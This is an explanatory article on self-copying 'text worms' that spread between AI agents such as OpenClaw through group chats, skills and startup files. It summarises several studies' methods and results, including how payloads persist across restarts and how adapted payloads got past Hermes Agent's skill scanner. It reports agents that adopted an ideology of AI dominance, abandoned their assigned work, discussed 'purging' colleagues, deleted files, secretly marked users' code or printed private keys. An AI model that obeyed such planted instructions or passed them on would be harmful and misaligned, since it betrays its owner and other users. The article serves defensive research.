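# Containing AI Agent Worms That Spread Through Messaging Channels

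## Assistants, channels and text that copies itself

A text worm is a piece of writing that spreads from one AI assistant to another. An assistant reads it in a message, saves a copy in its files and later sends that copy to other assistants, some of which do the same. The worm spreads through an assistant's ordinary work of reading messages, saving notes and posting replies, so the attacker needs no password and no flaw in anyone's code.

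An *assistant* is an AI agent that acts for one user and has tools, stored files and access to messages. Research papers usually say "agent". An assistant might answer its user's e-mail, or watch a group chat and report anything important. A *channel* is any medium through which assistants read each other's text, such as a group chat, e-mail or a forum. Text worms became a practical concern once people ran large numbers of assistants and let them read the same channels.

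### Inside an assistant

OpenClaw is an open-source program that people run on their own machines. It connects a language model to more than 50 messaging platforms, including Telegram, Discord and WhatsApp. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested a text worm on an isolated OpenClaw network, reports over 40,000 active installations, based on OpenClaw's own telemetry from April 2026.

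An assistant's language model takes a text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's messages in a club's group chat. The program builds one long text from the system prompt (the assistant's standing instructions), the user's request and the messages, in that order. The messages were written by forty other people and perhaps by their assistants. Role tags mark where each part begins and ends, but the model processes the whole text as a single sequence, and every token can influence the output, whoever wrote it. A message that arrives in the middle of a job is also added to that job by default, according to the *Agent runtime* page of OpenClaw's documentation.

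A model can only produce text. When that text has the form of a tool call, the program around the model carries out the call. OpenClaw's tools read and edit files, run commands on the computer, browse the web and send messages. Zhang and colleagues report that, in the default configuration, the program acts on the model's output without a check by a person or other software. Approval lists, limits on which files the assistant may access, and sandboxes (isolated environments for running commands) are available, but the owner has to set them up. Many owners instead write instructions telling the assistant to act first and not wait for permission.

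The difference between written instructions like these and settings matters for defence, because the model may not follow an instruction but cannot call a tool that the program does not offer. OpenClaw's main instruction file has a section about tools, but the documentation warns that this section is only guidance on how to use them. Removing a tool requires changing the program's configuration.

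A language model keeps no memory between sessions, so an assistant has to reread anything it seems to remember. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by a research group that runs several of these assistants, describes an assistant's stored files as a scaffold that gives the model a lasting identity and memory. The most important are the *startup files*, which the program loads into the model's instructions at the start of every session. OpenClaw loads AGENTS.md (operating instructions), SOUL.md (persona, tone and limits), IDENTITY.md (the assistant's name and manner), USER.md (a profile of the owner) and, if it exists, MEMORY.md (long-term notes). It keeps past conversations separately, in a database.

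Zhang and colleagues describe a rough order of trust among these texts. The model treats AGENTS.md and SOUL.md as authoritative, gives add-ons less weight and gives memory files the least. But the program does not enforce this order, and it does not check who wrote a startup file or whether anyone has changed it. The assistant can also edit the files, because they are plain text in its working folder. It can therefore copy a sentence from a stranger's chat message into one of them and later read that sentence as part of its own instructions.

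A *skill* is an add-on package that gives an assistant new instructions or tools. OpenClaw looks for skills in several folders, some inside the assistant's workspace and some elsewhere on the owner's computer. Owners can get skills from ClawHub, a community marketplace where any user can publish them. ClawHub automatically scans uploads for malware but does not require code review. An installed skill runs with all the assistant's privileges. It is unclear how well a malware scan could detect a skill whose harmful part is a paragraph of plain English.

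OpenClaw assistants interact in ordinary group chats, on Reddit, and on Moltbook, a social network built for AI agents. In most of these channels, they read text from both humans and other assistants.

### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in material that an assistant reads, so that the assistant follows them as if they came from its user. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a recruiter who screens applications with a language model. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat the line as a command rather than as part of the document.

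The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that language models will ever allow such a fix. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* explains that data and instructions are the same kind of thing inside a model, where "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to respect the distinction or add a filter that looks for suspicious text, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate the two.

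The NCSC prefers the term "confused deputy", which in security means a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on his behalf. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises organisations to treat the danger as a residual risk that no product removes and that careful design has to keep small. The possible harm depends on the model's tools, because an attacker who can steer the model can, at worst, do whatever he could do with direct access to them.

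Role tags record which part of the text came from whom, but a model can still mistake one role for another. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined what the tags do inside a model by putting identical passages of web text inside different role tags and training probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to recover the tag. Since the passages were the same in every role, the probes could learn only the trace that the tag left. The paper found that writing style leaves much the same trace as a tag does, and that style dominates when the two conflict. Text that imitates the style of a trusted role therefore registers inside the model as that role and takes on its authority. On this account, a model follows a stranger's order because it has mistaken the order for one from someone entitled to give it.

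Models refuse many injections, and Zhang and colleagues found stark differences among the five models they tested. But each refusal blocks the text only once, and in a busy channel the same text can reach many assistants, some of them more than once. It can keep spreading even if only a few of those attempts succeed.

### When the text copies itself

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines a computer worm as malware that spreads on a network by copying itself from one machine to another. The best-known recent case is WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. A conventional worm exploits a fixed set of software flaws, and defenders can stop it by patching them. Defenders have no equivalent patch for a text worm. The AgentWorm experiment excluded software exploits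 and relied on natural language and on tools that the assistants were meant to have.

An ordinary prompt injection affects the assistant that reads it and goes no further. For the text to become a worm, an assistant has to do three things with the *payload*, meaning the text being copied together with whatever else it tells the assistant to do:

1. **Store it.** The payload has to outlast the conversation in which it arrived, so the assistant must write it somewhere it will look again.
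2. **Act on it later.** Something has to bring the stored text back in front of the model. A startup file does this without any further effort by the attacker, because the program loads it at every session.
3. **Pass it on.** The assistant has to put the payload where other assistants will read it.

Zhang and colleagues call these persistence, execution and propagation, and they count an assistant as infected only if it meets all three conditions, with the payload in its core configuration file. This strict test excludes cases that an owner would surely want to know about, such as an assistant that has the payload only in a less important file, or one that stores the text but never posts it.

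For example, two neighbours, Anna and Ben, might each have an assistant that reads their street's group chat. An attacker posts a message containing a payload, and Anna's assistant copies the payload into AGENTS.md before the session ends. The next morning, the program loads AGENTS.md as usual, so the payload is now among the assistant's instructions, and the assistant includes it in its next reply to the group. Ben's assistant then receives the payload from a neighbour's assistant, and the attacker may have left the chat the day before.

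The outbreak can persist because the payload is stored in a startup file, which the assistant loads whenever it starts. Morris II, an earlier self-copying prompt for e-mail assistants, could make an assistant forward a poisoned message, but according to Zhang and colleagues, attacks of that type stop once the assistant no longer retrieves the message. Without the third step, the damage stays with one user, though it may still be serious for that user.

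A payload that copies itself is a worm even if it does not harm the assistant's owner. It may also include instructions to collect details about the owner's computer or waste its resources, for example. An assistant can infect others while it seems to its owner to be working normally.

### Worms that carry their own model

A text worm is a piece of writing that contains no model and depends on language models that other people already run. Press coverage in 2026 has focused more on malicious software that breaks into machines and runs its own model on them, a different threat that is often called an "AI worm" too.

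Guan and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, built a worm around a freely downloadable model that fits on a single graphics processor. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common vulnerabilities, it copied itself to 61.8% of the network on average. Their June 2026 preprint was still under peer review when it appeared. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a 12 October post from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices such as off-brand TV boxes. In their simplified tests, a model called GLM-5.2 and stronger ones could already complete the whole copying cycle. These results are early. In *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), an AFP report published by ETV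 Bharat, an outside computer scientist cautioned that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's work, and Anthropic's researchers called their estimate of how fast and how far such a worm could spread rough.

The two threats call for different defences. Zhou and Freeman write that a worm that carries its own model has "no centralized point to shut off". Companies that sell access to models cannot cut it off, because it does not use their services. Defenders have to fix the security holes it enters through and remove it from infected machines. A text worm depends at every step on systems that other people control. The operator of a channel can close it, the company that serves the model can filter its inputs and outputs, and the agent's owner can lock or replace the startup files. But the infection is prose in a file full of prose, so a virus scanner may have no distinctive pattern to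 detect.

Agent worms and ordinary malware sometimes overlap, because a payload can cause an assistant that runs commands to download a malicious program. The owner then has to remove that program as well as clean the text file. The payload still spreads from assistant to assistant as text, through a channel.

Switching off the channel is therefore the obvious response, and it stops new copies from arriving by that route. By then, though, some assistants have already read the text, and some of those have written it into files that their programs will load again later. This raises the question of what remains in these assistants after the channel is closed.

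## How a message infects one assistant and reaches the next

Anything that remains in an assistant after the channel closes got there through a file edit. The model reads a message and produces a tool call that changes AGENTS.md. In transcripts from Zhang and colleagues, the model reasons, coherently enough, that someone has asked for a legitimate configuration update, and it complies. The researchers don't count this as a jailbreak, in which an attacker gets a model to drop its safety rules.

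The AgentWorm payload changes the file in two places. It adds its harmful instructions to the section on starting a session, so the assistant carries them out whenever a session begins. It also adds a rule for group chats that makes the assistant attach the payload to its ordinary posts. Once the program has loaded both changes, someone saying hello can be enough to make the assistant send another copy.

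Zhang and colleagues include a trace of this happening among three assistants. The second assistant edited its AGENTS.md 25 seconds after the first one's message and ran the payload's command 12 seconds later. A third assistant then joined and greeted the group, and the second passed the payload to it. The whole sequence took just under two minutes. It was fast partly because the test system ran each delivered message in its own session, so the model read the edited file again almost immediately. The cycle would probably take longer if a session lasted all day.

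The security firm Zenity Labs separately showed the first half of the cycle. It had OpenClaw read a doctored document and gained lasting control over the assistant's SOUL.md, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem is so bad* from February 2026. The document did not copy itself to other assistants, so it was not a worm.

### The AgentWorm trials

Zhang and colleagues ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one computer inside a private network. Each copy had its own files, and the copies could reach each other only through a relay that stood in for a messaging platform. The researchers scripted only the first infection and whatever an attacker would prepare in advance, such as a web page. The infected assistant could then make up to three attempts to infect its target, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation. The researchers reset the whole system between trials.

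The payload travelled by one of three routes:

- **Web link.** The infected assistant posts an address, and the target fetches the instructions from that page.
- **Skill.** The infected assistant recommends a skill from ClawHub, and the skill's set-up instructions change the target's file.
- **Direct text.** The infected assistant sends the payload itself as a chat message.

One type of payload collected details about the owner's computer, a second wasted the computer's resources, and a third fetched new instructions from a web address the attacker controlled. The five models, three routes and three payload types gave 45 combinations, each tested 50 times, for 2,250 trials in total.

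A trial counted as a success only if it passed three checks. The payload's keywords had to be in the target's AGENTS.md. After a restart, the harmful part had to leave a marker file on the computer. The target also had to include the payload in its reply to a harmless prompt in a fresh channel. Overall, 63% of trials passed all three.

| Model | Web link | Skill | Direct text | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
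| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Changing only the model moved the worm's success rate from 40% to 84%. Minimax-M2.5 accepted almost anything that arrived as plain text. Kimi-K2.5 was the most resistant, but the worm still completed its cycle in 40% of trials. All the models tested except Nemotron-3-Super are among the ten that OpenClaw users run most through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

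Skills worked best overall, at 82%. The difference was clearest with GLM-5, at 39% for links and direct text but 90% for skills. Skills are meant to give an assistant new instructions, so a model may treat following them as normal operation even if it would refuse the same change when a stranger proposed it in chat. However, Zhang and colleagues list pre-installed skill packages among the parts they scripted, so it is unclear how often an assistant would have installed the skill on a neighbour's recommendation alone.

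The extra attempts raised the rate substantially for some models. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate went from 54% after the first attempt to 78% after up to three, so repetition overcame about half of its initial failures. GLM-5's rose only from 48% to 56%. Zhang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's rise to safety filters that weaken as the conversation goes on, but elsewhere they attribute most of its failures to output that the program could not parse. If the second explanation is right, the retries mostly gave a model that was already complying another chance to produce usable output. A test that sends each message once would underestimate the danger under either explanation.

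Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the worm's success does not depend on what the payload does. The average success rates for the three payload types (69%, 62% and 57%) loosely support this, but the individual results support it less. When GLM-5 received direct text, the payload that collected information succeeded in 62% of trials, while the one that fetched outside instructions succeeded in only 16%. A model that treats one harmful action as suspicious can apparently resist the whole worm as a result.

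An assistant can also become suspicious too late to prevent infection. Kimi-K2.5 had the payload in AGENTS.md in 65% of trials but carried out the harmful part in 48%, because it often blocked the command after the restart. It passed the payload on in 55%. An assistant that passes the payload on without carrying out its harmful part is a *carrier*. Carriers fail the second check, so the 40% in the table understates how many Kimi-K2.5 assistants were passing the worm on.

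### What survives each hop

The third check shows that a target would offer the payload to others, but not that any of them would accept it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues followed 90 chains of infection, 30 for each route, for up to five hops. A *hop* is one passage of the payload from an infected assistant to a new one. Chains lasted an average of 4.8 hops using skills, 4.1 using web links and 3.0 using direct text. Once a chain had reached a given assistant, the chance of the next hop was 96% for skills, 86% for web links and 74% for direct text.

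Links and skills last longer because each assistant only has to repeat a web address or the name of a skill, not the payload itself. The next assistant then gets the full text from the same page or package, so the payload doesn't change as it spreads.

With direct text, each assistant has to write the payload out again, and language models paraphrase. The payload included a step for checking the new copy against the old one, but after a few hops, orders still came to read like suggestions and the instructions for changing the file became vague. Paraphrasing does help an attacker in one way, because a filter that looks for an exact string will miss a reworded copy. Direct text also depends on nothing outside the channel, whereas a link or a skill stops working once somebody takes down the page or the package.

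Zhang and colleagues expect the worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often per hop outside the laboratory, because in a real group chat other messages compete for the model's attention, people may notice an odd request and step in, and the platform may cut or filter long posts. They also used fixed wordings and did not test which features of the text made it effective, so a differently written payload might do better or worse on any given model.

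### The same worm on another program

To check whether the worm works only because OpenClaw is badly built, Zhang and colleagues also tried it on Hermes Agent. The AI company Nous Research developed Hermes Agent independently, but its design is similar, with startup files, skills and connections to messaging platforms.

Two features of Hermes hindered the worm. Hermes scans skills for suspicious commands when the owner or the assistant installs them, and this scan blocked the original payloads every time. It also loads only a short description of each skill at the start of a session and fetches the full text when the conversation calls for it, so a payload inside a skill has no effect until then. The researchers adapted the payloads to both obstacles, and all three versions then passed the scan. With Minimax-M2.5 as the model and a skill as the route, the adapted worm succeeded in 57% of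 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw.

Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the weakness belongs to the general design and not to one program, though they tested only one route and the most compliant of their five models. The drop from 91% to 57% is also notable because neither obstacle was built to stop worms of this kind. Other work also suggests that the weakness is general. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) found spread over several hops in three unnamed open-source programs, and Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI's automated attacker discovered self-copying injections in simulations.

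### Spreading by conversation alone

A worm spreads much more easily when it can use a link or a skill. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether a text worm could spread among assistants that only talk to each other, where each one has to be persuaded to pass it on. They call this kind of worm a "mind virus". The four researchers come from Anthropic, its Fellows programme and EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Anthropic makes the Claude models, one of which did best in these tests.

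The researchers tested two kinds of payload. Ideological payloads give the assistant a belief or a goal, and action payloads get it to do something specific on its computer. The researchers had a language model rewrite candidate texts over many rounds and kept the ones that spread best. They tuned nearly all of the payloads on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the first of two experiments, six assistants share a programming project. They take jobs from a common list, work on the same files and can send each other private messages. One of them carries the payload from the start and can only send messages. After 30 turns, the researchers warn the other assistants that their context is about to disappear and give them a last chance to write in their memory files. A separate model then grades each memory file from 0 to 3. An assistant counts as infected only if its file scores 3, which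 means the file openly argues for the payload's cause.

In the second experiment, which forms a chain, two assistants talk for ten turns each, and then the researchers wipe the conversation and leave only the files. Every new assistant starts with OpenClaw's default SOUL.md. If the new assistant's files then contain the payload in a form likely to make it pass the payload on when it next wakes up, it goes on to meet fresh assistants. If a share *p* of meetings end in infection, the rough threshold for an outbreak is 1/*p*, and the worm tends to grow when each infected assistant meets more than that many others. For example, if half of meetings end in infection, each infected assistant would have to meet more than two others.

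### Which models took it up

Payloads promoting benign causes spread widely in the programming team. One promoted whale welfare, and a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 assistants responded by writing code for a whale translation project. They also planned to contact whale researchers, but they had no e-mail. GPT-5.4 adopted the cause in a payload about AI welfare and ended up writing notes on protecting machines from arbitrary memory erasure.

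Whether a harmful cause spread depended on the model. A payload calling for AI systems to dominate humans spread among assistants running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash. It failed with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini assistants that adopted it dropped their assigned work, wrote manifestos into shared files and discussed "purging" colleagues who had not joined. Assistants rarely took actions that could do real damage. In one trial out of 20, an assistant sent a command to the cloud service that hosted its machine.

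In the chain experiment, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to harmful content as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, so stronger models do not necessarily resist it better. The experiment used four action payloads, which made the assistant leave an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly mark its user's code, delete files from the home directory, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on Haiku even though it had rejected every harmful ideology, which suggests that a model that refuses harmful beliefs may still carry out harmful actions. A fifth payload, meant to steal secrets, did not spread on Haiku but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

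Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. It found the payload in its own SOUL.md, deleted it and warned the assistant it was supposed to infect. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less so with an empty SOUL.md. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that both models treated self-copying as wrong, whatever the payload asked for.

Infection and spread depended on an assistant's situation as well as its model. Assistants with an empty SOUL.md and nothing to do were the easiest to infect. Those with programming work spread the payload less, mostly because they got distracted. An infected assistant would wake up, find its project files and forget to pass the payload on. When the instructions presented the contact as part of a social network, assistants became more suspicious of what they read.

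### When the meaning goes and the copying stays

The ideological payloads changed as they spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran them through chains of up to ten hops and counted an assistant as infected if its files held anything likely to spread further, whether or not it resembled the original payload. They then scored the infected assistants' ideology by asking questions designed to bring it out. For many payloads, the ideology scores fell over successive hops while the infection rate held steady.

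One payload began as a claim that AI assistants depend on American technology and owe their existence to it. By the later hops, it had become a document about depending on the Linux system the assistants ran on. Another began as a demand for AI rights and ended as a pledge to treat the next assistant as real and ask it to do the same.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons why the message changes. Assistants tend to blend the new text into their original SOUL.md instead of overwriting it, so the file's advice about being helpful and resourceful dilutes the message. They also paraphrase the payload, and tend to shift it towards something they accept more readily. Both processes can remove the political content without affecting the spread. But a version that loses the request to pass it on isn't copied further, so the versions found late in a chain still contain that request.

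Direct text also decayed in the AgentWorm relay, but there the decay ended the infection chains. Some of this difference may come from how infections were counted. AgentWorm's trials checked the target's file for particular keywords. If the relay used the same check, it would have counted a garbled payload as a failure even if the payload was still spreading.

The rewriting process also produced payloads with instructions to copy them word for word, and these kept their content much better. The action payloads worked this way and spread at a nearly constant rate after a small drop at the second hop. Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), a Russian trade-press report on the study, describes longer runs of 20 hops in which all four survived to the end. Some changed along the way and infected new assistants more successfully than the originals.

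A late copy may therefore look nothing like the message that started the outbreak. An owner who finds a vague pledge about continuity in SOUL.md could easily take it for a quirk of the assistant and leave it there.

### Alarm and "limited" risk

The two teams judge the risk very differently, though they measured similar success rates. Zhang and colleagues warn that "these risks will only intensify" and want developers to change how such programs are built. Papadopoulos and colleagues see a "real but currently limited risk". Direct text succeeded in 55% of AgentWorm trials. In the chain experiment, the first infected assistant succeeded in 61% of its attempts, and later ones with the payload in SOUL.md succeeded in 55%. The similarity is partly coincidence, since the models and tests differ, but neither team found that conversation alone usually fails.

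Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. AgentWorm tested five models, none of them from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. "Mind Viruses" included models from all three companies, and the most resistant were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. AgentWorm's average across its five models is therefore of little use for judging an assistant that runs on either of those two, though it is more relevant to the many OpenClaw owners who choose the models AgentWorm tested.

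Newer models may be harder to infect. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after the models in both papers, fails six times less often on its hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* notes that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed. If a worm succeeded at that rate, each infected assistant would have to reach more than 26 others for the outbreak to grow. That would be hard in a family chat but not on a large forum. The number needed is probably higher, because the assistant must store the text and pass it on as well as obey it once.

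The tasks differed too. AgentWorm could use a link or a skill and had three attempts at each target, whereas a payload in the "Mind Viruses" chain had to spread by persuasion in a single conversation. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried a harder setting, a local imitation of Moltbook, where the payload had to spread through public posts. Their method produced no successful text worm there, because other posts diluted the message and infected assistants' reposts were too weak to infect other assistants. The researchers got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a conventional malicious script that overwrote SOUL.md directly.

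The researchers then searched 1.4 million posts from the real Moltbook, up to March 2026. About 2,000 looked like attempts to start a text worm, but the researchers found no convincing case of one assistant infecting a second, which then infected a third. In the most prominent attempt, seven bots posting in sync wrote most of the messages, and activity died out soon after they stopped.

Each paper's definition of infection misses something different. AgentWorm counts an assistant as infected only if the harmful part runs, so it leaves out carriers. The chain experiment includes them because it judges an assistant by what its files would make it pass on. The programming-team experiment looks for open support in a memory file, so it can miss an assistant that never writes a memory file. DeepSeek V3.2 scored low on the AI-welfare payload for this reason, and the researchers suspect a lack of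 ability more than resistance.

The word "limited" also reflects a judgement about attackers. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an effective payload takes effort to produce and may not work on other models, while anyone who wants to reach many assistants on an open forum can flood it with posts. They note that attackers could use better methods than theirs, so a model that resists their method is not necessarily safe. They expect attackers to have more reason to use self-spreading text inside companies. If only one or two assistants there read messages from outside, text that passes from assistant to assistant may be the only way to reach one with special permissions.

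## Where the infection stays after the message is gone

Suppose the administrator of Anna and Ben's street chat finds the attacker's message and deletes it. Anna's assistant has already copied the payload into AGENTS.md, and OpenClaw doesn't check that file against anything, so the copy remains. A startup file is only one of several places where an assistant can keep a payload.

| Place | What brings the text back | How long it lasts | Effect of deleting the original message |
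|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The program sends the conversation to the model again at each step | Until the session ends or someone resets it | Probably none once the assistant has received the message |
| Memory file | The assistant opens the file, or the program loads it | Until someone edits or deletes it | None |
| Startup file | The program loads it at every session | Until someone edits or replaces it | None |
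| Installed skill | The program loads the skill at the start of a session or when a task calls for it | Until someone uninstalls it | None |
| Scheduled task | A timer | Until someone cancels the task | None |
| Searchable store of past messages | A search that matches the current task | Until someone deletes the entry and its copies | None if the store keeps its own copy |
| Standing order to fetch a web page | The stored order sends the assistant to the page | As long as both the order and the page exist | None |

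The last column is mostly inferred from how each place works, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test what happens when someone deletes the message. The closest evidence comes from *Hidden in Memory* (2026), in which outside text got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false memories about their users. Those memories could still influence the assistants after the original text was gone.

The current conversation is the only place where the payload disappears without anyone removing it, but by then it may have been copied elsewhere. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bad Memory* that some assistants update their files when a conversation ends, which can turn a temporary copy into a lasting one.

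A skill can leave a payload in a startup file or in the skill itself. In the AgentWorm trials, the skill's set-up instructions changed AGENTS.md, so an owner who only uninstalled the skill would still have the infected startup file. Removing the skill from ClawHub would stop new installations but presumably wouldn't affect the copies people already have. On Hermes Agent, the payload stayed inside the skill and came back when a conversation called for that skill. Hermes also uses one SOUL.md for the whole machine, so a payload in that file would affect every session on it.

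A standing fetch order may take up only a line or two of a startup file, since the harmful instructions are on the attacker's page. In one of AgentWorm's three payload types, the assistant fetched the page at the start of each session and followed what it found, so the attacker could change the assistant's behaviour without infecting it again. Zhang and colleagues argue that such an order could keep working even if the assistant couldn't run commands on the computer. But in their tests, the payload used a command to fetch the page, and blocking commands stopped it. Taking down the page would also cut the attacker off, but the order would stay in the file and could work again if the page came back. An owner who finds the order can't tell from the file what the assistant has been doing, because the page may have changed since.

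### Five restarts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether restarting an infected assistant removes the infection. They ran ten trials for every combination of route and payload type, restarting the assistant five times in each trial. In all 90 trials, the payload was still in AGENTS.md after the fifth restart.

The assistants also kept acting on the payload. On average, they carried out its harmful part after 90% of restarts when it had arrived through a skill, 82% when it had arrived through a web link and 78% when it had arrived as direct text. A restart without harmful behavior therefore did not mean that the payload was gone.

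Finding no removals in 90 trials is strong evidence for the conditions tested, though the true removal rate could still be around 3%. Those conditions were fairly narrow. The paper doesn't name a model for this test, and its default, Minimax-M2.5, is the most compliant of the five. Five restarts in a row are also weak evidence about months of ordinary work, when an assistant might rewrite or shorten its own files for unrelated reasons.

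### Why the assistant leaves the payload alone

The payload first arrives as a chat message from someone else, so the model can at least consider whether that person should be changing its configuration. After a restart, the same text loads from the configuration file as part of the assistant's own instructions. The file doesn't record who wrote each line, and the role tags that marked the message as external now mark it as part of the system prompt. Even a model that respects the tags perfectly therefore has a reason to obey it.

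Zhang and colleagues write that the model doesn't recheck whether an instruction in AGENTS.md is legitimate. They saw the same problem when they added a protective rule to the file. The model processed the rule and the payload together, gave them equal authority, and tended to follow whichever was more specific about what to do next.

They conclude that an assistant never corrects the infection itself, but this is too strong as a general claim. In the "Mind Viruses" experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the payload from its own SOUL.md, and Gadgil and colleagues found more cases in two coding assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

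Gadgil and colleagues planted payloads directly in the files of a fictional software engineer. One payload told the assistant to add code that printed the engineer's private login key, another to install an outdated package with known security holes, and a third to recommend a particular credit card. The researchers then gave the assistant a relevant task, an unrelated task and another relevant task, each in a new session, and checked whether the payload was still there at the end. They ran each combination of model and payload ten times.

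| Model | Relevant tasks in which the assistant followed the payload | Runs in which the payload was still there at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 73% |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused the login-key payload every time but never removed it from the file. With the credit-card payload, it identified the planted lines, ignored them and asked the user whether to delete them. Asking is reasonable, since an assistant shouldn't edit its owner's files lightly, but the payload stays if the owner doesn't answer. Gadgil and colleagues note that people sometimes switch to a cheaper model when they approach a usage limit, and that model may follow the instructions that Opus refused.

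The two OpenAI models were more likely to edit. GPT-5.2 removed the login-key payload in all ten runs and GPT-5.5 in eight, and both sometimes wrote a security rule in its place. But GPT-5.2 didn't recognise the outdated package as an attack. While tidying up, it moved that instruction from an ordinary notes file into AGENTS.md, which made the infection worse because the program would load the instruction every time.

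A payload can also survive in the assistant's work. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the login-key payload in 60% of first tasks and 100% of second ones. By the second task, the project already contained the key-printing code, and Gadgil and colleagues think the model took it as a precedent. An owner who cleaned only the startup file would have left that code in the project.

The researchers put these payloads in place by hand, and the payloads did not copy themselves. In early attempts, Gadgil and colleagues found it hard to use outside text to get Claude Code or Codex to overwrite its own memory files, so infection may be less likely on these programs than in the OpenClaw trials. But once a payload is in the files, it may stay there even if the model refuses it.

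### SOUL.md and ordinary files

Where the payload is stored strongly affects whether the assistant spreads it. In their chain experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues compared infected assistants by which file held the payload. The program automatically loaded only SOUL.md into the model's instructions. The assistant had to open every other file itself, including MEMORY.md, which OpenClaw treats as a startup file.

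| Where the payload was | Share of attempts to spread | New assistant infected | Infected assistant failed to pass it on | New assistant didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The 55% and 17% are averages over all attempts. By the rough 1/*p* threshold, an assistant with the payload in SOUL.md would have to contact about two others to keep an outbreak going, compared with about six if the payload were in another file.

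Most of the gap between ordinary files and SOUL.md comes from assistants that never pass the payload on. An assistant with the payload in an ordinary file starts up without it in its instructions, and either overlooks or disregards it. When such an assistant does pass the payload on, the recipient becomes infected a little over half the time, compared with about 70% when the sender's SOUL.md is infected.

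The comparison isn't controlled, because the assistants chose where to save the text. Those that kept it out of SOUL.md may have been more reluctant from the start. Claude Haiku 4.5 in particular tended not to overwrite SOUL.md with an ideology, and payloads evolved for that model relied on extra files the assistant created. An owner who inspects only the startup files could miss these.

A notes file can be nearly as dangerous as a startup file if the assistant has a standing reason to read it. In the *Bad Memory* experiments, the instruction to install the outdated package was in a notes file that the program didn't load automatically, yet Claude Opus 4.7 followed it in nine out of ten single-session trials. The startup files in that workspace told the assistant to consult other files, and the notes were relevant to its programming task.

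### How stored text gets back to the model

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes the common pattern behind these cases. First, text that an attacker has influenced goes into a stored file. Later, a read puts that text back in front of the model. Then the model does something risky, such as sending a message or changing a setting. The paper writes this as

W(*f*, *t*<sub>w</sub>) ≺ R(*f*, *t*<sub>r</sub>) ≺ A(*t*<sub>a</sub>),

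where *f* is the file, W is the write, R is the read, A is the risky action, and the times run in the order *t*<sub>w</sub> < *t*<sub>r</sub> < *t*<sub>a</sub>. Days may pass between the steps, and none of them looks wrong by itself. An assistant is allowed to write notes, read them and send messages. A filter that examines each message as it arrives has nothing to examine on the morning when the payload comes back from the assistant's own disk.

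A read is dangerous only if it puts the file's text, or a free paraphrase of it, into the model's context. The paper calls this an "exposed read". If a small program checks the file's format and returns an error code, the model never sees the text. The paper therefore treats reading as more dangerous than writing, though security engineers usually worry more about who can write to a file. It also proposes a defence that interrupts the sequence at the read.

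The researchers built a tool that analyses an agent program's source code and traces which stored files can reach the model. They ran it on three open-source programs, identified only as Frameworks A, B and C because the developers were still fixing the problems. It found 31 places where an assistant could store text that would later return to the model, with 11 in A, 12 in B and 8 in C. The programs loaded text from 26 of these places into the user's part of the prompt and from the other five into the system prompt.

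The main target was the scheduled task file. Some agent programs wake the assistant at regular intervals, read a file of pending jobs and let the model decide whether to act, which the paper calls a heartbeat. If the payload is in that file, the assistant reads it at the next interval even if nobody has sent a message or restarted anything. When the assistant's scheduled output goes to a shared chat, other assistants may read the payload there. The interval then largely determines how fast the worm spreads.

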